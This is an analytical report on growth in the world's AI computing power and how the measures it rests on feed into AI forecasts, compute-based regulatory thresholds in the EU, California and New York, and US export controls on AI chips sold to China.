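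If sales grow at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. With sales rising 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 340 million at the end of 2028. Extending the 3.3-fold trend instead gives 720 million for 2028. The lower rate is the safer basis for a forecast, because the 2023 surge came from a jump in demand after ChatGPT that is unlikely to recur on the same scale. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia and starts in 2019, shows 2.3-fold annual growth.

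These series also count chips when their makers sell them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in use at that point if operators take three months to install a chip, and about 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year.

Counting chips can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled because Google was buying more powerful chips.

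### Faster growth for AI agents

Operations per second can miss growth too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the world's AI chips in two ways. Their combined 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold in a year, in line with the trend in sales. Their capacity for running AI agents, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6-fold. The gap widens quickly if both rates continue:

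| | 8-bit speed | Capacity for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.7 months | 5.5 months |
| Growth after one year | 2.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Growth after two years | 6.8 times | 21 times |
| Growth after three years | 18 times | 97 times |

At the slower rate, 97-fold growth would take 4.8 years. A forecaster who used 8-bit speed to predict when companies could run a certain number of agents might therefore give a date almost two years too late.

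But one year of data can't establish a trend, and much of the difference probably comes from a single change of chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 fell from 95% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024 to 5% a year later. On the index, each unit of 8-bit speed is worth ten times as much in a GB300 as in an H100, so the average value of the stock rises as GB300s replace H100s and stops rising once nearly all the chips are new.

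Consider a simple model in which the world has only H100s and GB300s, all new purchases are GB300s, and total 8-bit speed grows 2.6-fold each year. Suppose GB300s provide 38% of the 8-bit speed at the start. This share is plausible, since Blackwell GPUs made up about 35% of the computing power sold from 2022 to September 2025. Capacity for agents then grows 4.6-fold in the first year, as Li found, but 3.0-fold in the second and 2.7-fold in the third. Total growth over the three years is 39-fold, less than half of what it would be at a constant 4.6-fold a year.

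Nvidia reports that GB300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. It credits this to the GB300's 72-GPU scale-up group, which is nine times the size of an H200 server's. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, has groups no larger than the GB300's, so it doesn't repeat the part of the gain that came from larger groups.

Rubin may still bring another jump. NVIDIA reports that on the AgentX benchmark, Rubin produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt, at 160 tokens per second for each user. A GB300 can probably serve very few users at that speed, so the ratio is a poor guide to ordinary use. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB300's, so the gap between 8-bit speed and capacity for agents will keep widening only if Rubin's capacity for agents is more than 3.5 times as high. Benchmark results so far vary too much to show whether it is. If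 each generation brought such a jump, the one-off gains would add up to a lasting increase in the growth rate.

Both rates also depend on spending that can't keep growing 70% a year for long. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Three more years of that growth would bring it to nearly $5 trillion a year.

### Hardware assumptions in published forecasts

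The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, has projected how much power a hypothetical leading developer will need up to 2028 and compared the result with the total power capacity of the United States and the world. The projection is based on the current and expected power efficiency of Nvidia's main chips, although Anthropic, one of the leading developers, uses TPUs and Trainium heavily.

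The error from this assumption appears modest for chips now in wide use. By Epoch AI's power figures, Nvidia's B300 draws about 550 watts per H100-equivalent, a TPU v7 about 410 and a Trainium2 about 740. For the same amount of computing, TPU v7s therefore draw a quarter less power than B300s, and Trainium2s a third more. At recent growth rates, a difference of a third equals about four months of growth.

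Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world could produce also covers only Nvidia hardware, specifically the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI puts these chips at roughly 40% of the world's operations per second and assumes that all of them are in 72-GPU racks. If the remaining chips produced as many tokens per operation, world supply would be 2.5 times the estimate. If they produced a tenth as many, as H100s do on the newer index, they would add only 15%. The estimate is therefore a better measure of the capacity of Nvidia's Blackwell racks than of the world's total.

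To project supply, Epoch AI compared growth in the combined peak speed of the world's chips, which was 3.4-fold a year, with growth in their combined memory bandwidth, which was 4.1-fold. Supply can grow at the faster rate while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but eventually arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the slower rate applies. Epoch AI found little difference between the two rates in practice and used the slower one.

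Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. If supply starts at 20 billion, the estimate for the shortest requests, and demand at 4 billion, demand overtakes supply after 18 months with supply growing 3.4-fold a year, or after 25 months with 4.6-fold growth. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, the high estimate of demand already exceeds supply. A better measure of inference capacity would therefore move the forecast date of a shortage by some months, but a shortage would still be forecast unless demand growth also slowed. Epoch AI's demand figures are rough and assume a fixed model size, although developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from smaller models.

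The growth rate of the world's stock of AI computing power also limits how fast the leading developers can expand. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years if their computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. If the world's grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in three years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that would then be very hard to maintain.

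### From computing power to capability

The final step of the forecast, from computing power to capability, depends less on chips than the earlier steps do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around April 2024 and notes that it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

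Growth in chip sales was slowing at the time, so a forecast that extrapolated capability from chip counts would have missed the acceleration. The newest models exceeded even the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

Reasoning and reinforcement learning make the type of chip more important because both require a model to generate a lot of text, and newer chips have improved more at this than their 8-bit speed implies. If reinforcement learning continues to provide much of developers' progress, forecasts based on peak operations will understate how much reinforcement learning developers can do.

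### A separate model for each architecture

Shafiq and Biewer (2026) argue in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* that forecasters should stop extending a single trend. They point to the gap between peak and achieved speed, and also object that the usual measures, such as HBM bandwidth, don't suit every chip design.

One of Shafiq and Biewer's examples, FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, is unconvincing. They conclude that its FLOP are a different unit of work from a GPU's because the chip works on tensor contractions, a more general operation than multiplying two matrices. But a contraction still consists of multiplications and additions. The chip may reuse each number it fetches more often, which would raise its utilisation without changing what a FLOP is.

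Shafiq and Biewer propose a separate scaling model for each architecture, which would track the limits imposed by its design, by the tools and factories that produce it, and by the way operators deploy it. Groq's LPU, for example, is limited by the density and cost of SRAM and by the number of chips a large model needs. Cerebras is limited by how many wafer-sized chips TSMC can make, and GPUs mainly by low utilisation. The forecaster would then estimate how fast each architecture could grow without its main constraint. In 2026, Shafiq and Biewer described the framework as early-stage, and it had not yet produced forecasts to compare with Epoch AI's.

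They concede that GPUs are likely to remain dominant until 2028, so extending the current trend may not cause large errors before then. Simple arithmetic supports the concession. If a new type of chip takes a share s of spending and delivers k times as much computing power per dollar as the rest, it multiplies the total bought by:

1 + s × (k − 1)

A chip that was ten times as good but took 2% of spending would add 18% to total computing power, or about two months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. With 20% of spending, it would multiply the total by 2.8, or just over a year of growth. A new architecture therefore has to win a large part of the market before it can change the overall trend, and it would show up in sales data first.

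However, the trend can account only for the chips that forecasters count, and Epoch AI's sales data leave out Groq, Cerebras, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's own chips. The trend also held through the switch from the H100 to Blackwell only when measured in operations. The 8-bit series shows little of the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, much of which came from changes within GPUs, such as more memory and larger groups. Separate models for GPUs, LPUs and wafers would not capture such changes either, unless they covered deployment in as much detail as Shafiq and Biewer propose.

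Their strongest argument for a lasting change in the growth rate is that AI can speed up chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

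Shortening the interval between chip generations has a compounding effect on computing power, unlike a one-time improvement in a chip. If each generation multiplies performance per dollar by G and a new one arrives every T years, performance per dollar grows by a factor of G^(1/T) a year. Halving T squares that factor, so the recent 1.49 would become 2.2. If spending still rose by 70% a year, computing power would then grow 3.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

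This assumes that each generation would bring as large a gain as before, which is doubtful. Part of the gain comes from new manufacturing processes. Chipmakers also need factory and packaging capacity, which faster design does not provide.

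## Legal thresholds on training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a test that developers can apply before a model is finished. The European Union and California both use the number of operations in training. Developers can plan this number, and it doesn't depend on which chips they use.

### Current thresholds

The EU's AI Act, as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties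 began in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that trains a model above this threshold, or starts to, must publish a report when it releases the model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

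New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that New York's bill, unlike California's, also had a dollar threshold. Later amendments replaced the dollar threshold with a revenue test like California's. Congress has not enacted a compute threshold, but one Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

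President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first such threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article.

### Why lawmakers count operations

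A count of operations treats all chips alike. A threshold in chip-hours would need revising with every new generation of chips.

Heim and Koessler give several other reasons for using training compute. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce the number of operations without making the model worse. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

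They recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter, to determine which models developers and regulators must examine. The results of the examination would then determine most of the safeguards. They don't claim that training compute measures danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise.

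Compute thresholds protect small developers less as chips improve, because the same number of operations costs less. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million on rented H100s. Their estimate implies that each H100 performed about 710 trillion operations per second, or 72% of its 16-bit peak, which is plausible only with 8-bit training. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the cost would have been about $12.6 million. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures for the cost of owning chips, a developer could now perform 10^25 operations for about $6.4 million on GB300s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or $2.9 million on Rubins at 8 bits and 20% utilisation.

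More models therefore cross the EU threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as over the threshold, and of several others that were probably over it. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to cross it within months.

### What the totals include

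Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The total covers any computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 samples of private training data and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations used to write all 100 count. The same logic should apply to the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning.

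Providers can leave out the computation used for evaluations, failed experiments and generating data that they make public. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "parent". The computation used to train the parent doesn't count towards the student's total.

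Suppose a developer distils a parent with 200 billion active weights into a student with 20 billion, using 15 trillion tokens:

| Step | Operations | Counts towards the student's total in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent on 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Running the parent on the student's 15 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 | Probably, as generation of training data |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

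The student's total is 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, although the whole process took 3.2 × 10^25. The parent would exceed the threshold, but its provider would have no duties under the Act for that model if it never reached the EU market.

California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could calculate different totals for the same model under California and EU rules.

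### Estimates near the threshold

EU providers can estimate their total from the model's design or from the hardware, but the result must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. In the Joint Research Centre's comparison, the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, which is more than the 30% margin.

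One of the Commission's examples shows how easily a hardware estimate can go wrong. For a language model with one billion weights, the guidelines multiply 370,000 hours of H100 time by the chip's 16-bit peak and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At six operations per weight per token, that would require about 110 trillion training tokens, but no other language model in the annex used more than 36 trillion. If this model used 36 trillion, utilisation would be only 16%, unless the H100s were also doing other work, such as running a parent model. In a larger run, a threefold error like this could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold of 10^25 operations.

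The guidelines also leave some choices to the provider. They call for a chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying the number format or excluding sparse rates, although their examples use dense 16-bit rates. For training on several types of chip, the guidelines recommend an average peak weighted by the number of each type. This gives the correct total compute only if the average utilisation gives more weight to the faster chips. If 4,000 GB300s run at 20% of their 16-bit peak and 4,000 H100s at 40%, using a simple average of the two utilisation rates overstates total compute by 17%.

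### Short formats and whole numbers

Switching to faster 4-bit arithmetic doesn't help a developer avoid the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training still takes the same number of operations, and the developer reaches the threshold sooner because the chips perform them faster.

Counting all operations equally is accurate to the extent that short-format operations contribute as much to the model as longer-format ones. If 4-bit training produces a slightly worse model, the rule overstates that model's capabilities, which makes it more cautious.

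Another gap in the EU's wording is that it covers only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler advise lawmakers to write "operations" instead, so that a threshold would still apply if developers began to train with integers. California's law already includes integer operations. The gap matters little while developers train almost entirely in floating-point formats, but some Chinese chips' 8-bit ratings are already for integer operations.

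### Cheaper generation

Better inference hardware lets developers do much more reinforcement learning before they reach a threshold. For a model the size of Kimi K2.6, with about 32 billion active weights, initial training on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which leaves 6.2 × 10^24 below the EU threshold. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, each token takes eight operations per active weight, two to generate it and six to train on it. The model could then generate about 24 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold.

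Under the earlier limits for long conversations, 10,000 H100s in groups of eight would need about six months to generate that much text, while the same number of GB300s in groups of 72 would need less than two weeks. The H100s would do better in larger groups, and the calculation leaves out the operations in attention. Newer chips don't change the number of operations per token, so the threshold still limits the total number of operations, but they make it practical to use far more of that total for reinforcement learning.

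An operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model more than one spent on initial training. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compare two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They think o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which took less than 10% as much computation as the initial training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%, although part of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning before answering. They think the same amount of extra initial training would have made almost no difference.

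### The case against compute thresholds

Epoch AI and its co-writers identify three problems, the first of which is the unequal value of operations. The second is that developers use computation in ways that the rules don't count, such as distillation. Their example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. The third is that connecting a finished model to tools, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, makes it more capable without extra training.

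The EU's rules partly address the second problem, because they count the computation used to generate private synthetic data. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as the model's initial training. But the rules exclude the training of parent models and reward models. The third problem affects any rule based only on the model. To address it, Heim and Koessler propose evaluating models with the tools and extra training that developers are likely to give them.

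Epoch AI and its co-writers expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most computation, so they don't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. A threshold can still identify which models deserve scrutiny, but it is less useful for finding a small model that gained its capabilities through distillation or reinforcement learning. The EU can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices it.

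The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler largely accept that compute is a poor guide, but argue that a crude measure can still work as a first filter. They answer the concern about obsolescence by arguing that training methods improve gradually and that regulators can adjust the threshold.

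Training methods have improved quickly, however. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a developer can now use about 10^24 operations to match a model that took 10^25 then.

The EU has been slow to update its compute threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when developments such as "increased hardware efficiency" make that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text still had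 the 2024 figure, so Hooker's warning about obsolescence looks stronger now than when Heim and Koessler answered it.

It is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make smaller training runs more capable. Better chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more developers train a model with 10^25 operations and let the leaders train larger ones, without making a model of that size any more dangerous. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is another reason to raise the threshold as the leaders advance, but a regulator worried about an absolute level of danger would lower it.

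### Thresholds on clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would reach the order's other threshold, a total of 10^26 operations, in 29 days. The cluster threshold was a rate, so unlike the total, it depended on the chip and the number format, and the order didn't specify a format.

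The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second at their dense peak. The last column uses an alternative measure, which multiplies each of a chip's rates by the number of bits and takes the highest result. The limit for this measure is equivalent to 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | – | 101,000 |
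| Amazon Trainium3 | 149,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 79,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 | 11,000 |

The choice of number format changed how many H100s it took to reach the threshold from about 100,000 to 50,000. With Rubins, the number of chips would change almost ninefold. At 4 bits, 40 racks of Rubins would reach the threshold, and by Nvidia's figures they would need only about 7 megawatts. The 10,500 GB300s that Reflection AI used for reinforcement learning reach 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, well below the threshold, but 1.6 × 10^20 at 4 bits, which is above it.

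A government that revived such a rule could set a reference format, such as dense 16-bit arithmetic. This would be simple, but it would understate Rubin's usefulness to developers that train in 8-bit formats. Some chips, including Google's TPU 8t, also lack a published 16-bit rate. Weighting each operation by its bit length avoids having to choose a format and gives less credit for operations in very short formats. US export controls already do this for individual chips, using a measure called total processing performance.

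### Other remedies

For training compute, it would be a mistake to weight operations by bits instead of counting them equally. If the EU counted a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a developer that switched to 4 bits could perform 4 × 10^25 operations before crossing the 10^25 threshold. The resulting model would be much more capable than one trained with 10^25 operations at 16 bits, unless 4-bit training turned out to be far less effective. Developers would also have to record how many operations they performed in each format, which equal counting doesn't require.

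Capability tests would address the critics' main complaint more directly, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how it was trained. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers can tune models to do well or badly on a known test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend capability tests as the second step, after a compute threshold has identified which models to test. Setting the threshold somewhat below the compute used to train the most advanced models would allow for capability gains from reinforcement learning and distillation, but would require more testing.

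Some proposals add a spending threshold to exempt developers with small budgets. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the California Assembly's analysis, developers would have calculated that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Companies that make their own chips therefore could not have reported only their internal costs. But as computing became cheaper, developers could have trained larger models without reaching $100 million.

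A revenue test like the one in SB 53 doesn't depend on the price of chips. It can miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has few sales, though in California such a company still has to publish reports on its models and report safety incidents. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest going further and regulating AI developers as organisations, which would make it less important to decide which operations belong to which model.

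## Export controls and the measures they use

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses a chip's specifications to decide whether it needs a licence. The bureau has changed the relevant specifications several times, and after each of the first two rules Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. Export rules have to measure the chip itself, unlike training thresholds, which count operations that are the same on every chip. If the measure is poor, a very useful chip can be exported without a licence.

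### TPP and performance density

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

The term "total processing performance" (TPP) comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters calculate TPP from the chip's dense rate, and if the chip handles several number formats, they use the format that gives the highest TPP. The last column of the table shows performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres.

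| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | about 22 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | about 37 |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 16-bit rates of the A100 and B200. Most older chips have about the same TPP in every format, but the GB300's TPP is 60,000 when calculated from its 4-bit speed and 40,000 when calculated from its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic doesn't benefit from the extra 4-bit performance.

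The Bureau added density because buyers could easily have avoided a limit on TPP alone. If a designer divided the H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 2023 limit of 4,800, and a buyer could link four of them to get the H100's full speed. But each would still have the H100's density of 19.4. The 2023 rule therefore also covers data centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. Dividing the H100 into ten would bring each chip's TPP below 1,600, but the buyer would have to split every model over ten times as many chips.

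### The A800, H800 and H20

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100's links run at 600 and the H100's at 900. Nvidia cut the links to 400 and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800, without reducing their arithmetic speed for AI work. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but developers can arrange a model so that less data crosses the links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

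The 2023 rule dropped the link test and relied on TPP and density, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also created a less strict category with lower limits, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just below the TPP limit in the first case and the density limit in the second. Because the rule no longer limited links and did not limit memory, Nvidia could give the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and better memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35.

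### Why the H20 was useful for inference

Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so the H20's slow arithmetic slowed it little at this stage. The table gives upper limits for two of each chip running Llama 3.1 70B, with one byte per weight and one byte per number in the key-value cache.

| | Two H20s | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | 4,736 | 31,648 |
| Prefill | 4,200 tokens/s | 28,000 tokens/s |
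| Decode, one user | 114 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| Decode, memory full of 8,000-token conversations | 93 users, 3,700 tokens/s in total | 68 users, 2,900 tokens/s in total |

The H20s produce almost 30% more text than the H100s with less than a sixth of the TPP, but they are much worse at prefill. If every request had 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the chips did one phase at a time, the H100s would handle more than three times as many requests. An operator could avoid most of this penalty by saving caches between requests, or by using other chips for prefill, such as H800s bought before the 2023 rule.

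The choice of measure affects estimates of how much computing power the controls have kept out of China. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. A million H20s would have the TPP of 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau first restricted memory as a component, adding controls on HBM in its December 2024 rules (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). These controls made it harder for Chinese designers to obtain the memory their own chips need. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive them.

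In January 2026, memory bandwidth became part of the test for complete chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, gives the same limits.

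Exporters still need a licence for restricted chips that fall below both limits, but the Bureau now decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. It still presumes refusal for restricted chips that reach either limit. The table shows how various chips compare, using their makers' dense rates.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
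| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | None on the chip (150,000 from SRAM) | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 4,900 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | No |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's rating, so the Bureau apparently chose it to include that chip. The H200 is well below both limits, although its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and almost ten times the lowest limit in the 2023 rule.

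An applicant must also meet many conditions. The rule's summary limits the new policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product, so if US customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau together may receive at most 500,000. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers. The buyer must screen its users, and the application must list any intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to check their TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity.

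The policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. By default, the Bureau still refuses licences for shipments to China from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that those subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are.

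### What became of the H200 sales

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

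In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong.

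These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,600 per chip, Epoch AI's average price for 2025, $2.4 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported stockpile figure may be too high. Either way, an analyst who counted every licensed H200 as part of China's computing power would overstate it several-fold.

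### What the two limits leave out

The January rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the traffic between a chip and its DRAM, including HBM and the GDDR memory of graphics cards. It doesn't count SRAM, which a Groq 3 LPU reads at 23 times the bandwidth limit. The LPU would still need a licence, because its TPP of 9,600 is twice the 2023 limit, and it probably came too late to meet the condition that a chip was already on sale in January. But DRAM bandwidth is a useful measure of inference speed only for chips that keep their weights in DRAM.

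SRAM-based chips are easier to restrict when their TPP is counted together. Kimi K2.6 would fill eight racks of LPUs, which have a combined TPP of almost 20 million. Cerebras' wafer would exceed the TPP limit by itself, even if its dense rate were only a tenth of the sparse rate Cerebras advertises.

Trainium3 is a harder case for the rule. Its TPP is a third of the GB300's, and it would qualify on both measures, yet the two chips produced about the same output in SemiAnalysis' agent benchmark. An export application would still have to meet all the other conditions.

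The rule also requires exporters to state a chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity, but it limits neither. Both can matter greatly for large models. In the earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6 with 100,000-token conversations, an H200 in a group of eight can produce at most about 480 tokens per second if each user gets 50 tokens per second. In a group of 72, it could produce about 1,270, because each chip would hold a smaller share of the weights. Each chip's TPP and DRAM bandwidth would be the same in both groups.

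### A limit on groups of chips

A limit per chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer can connect. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, less than a third of a GB200's, but a CloudMatrix system with 384 of them has a total TPP of about 4.6 million, compared with 2.9 million for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Huawei also plans clusters of 15,488 chips with 120 exaFLOPS, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That is about 7,700 TFLOPS per chip, presumably at 4 bits.

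In November 2026 the Bureau introduced a limit on total TPP, but for a different reason. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips located in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau treated cloud computing as outside its export rules.

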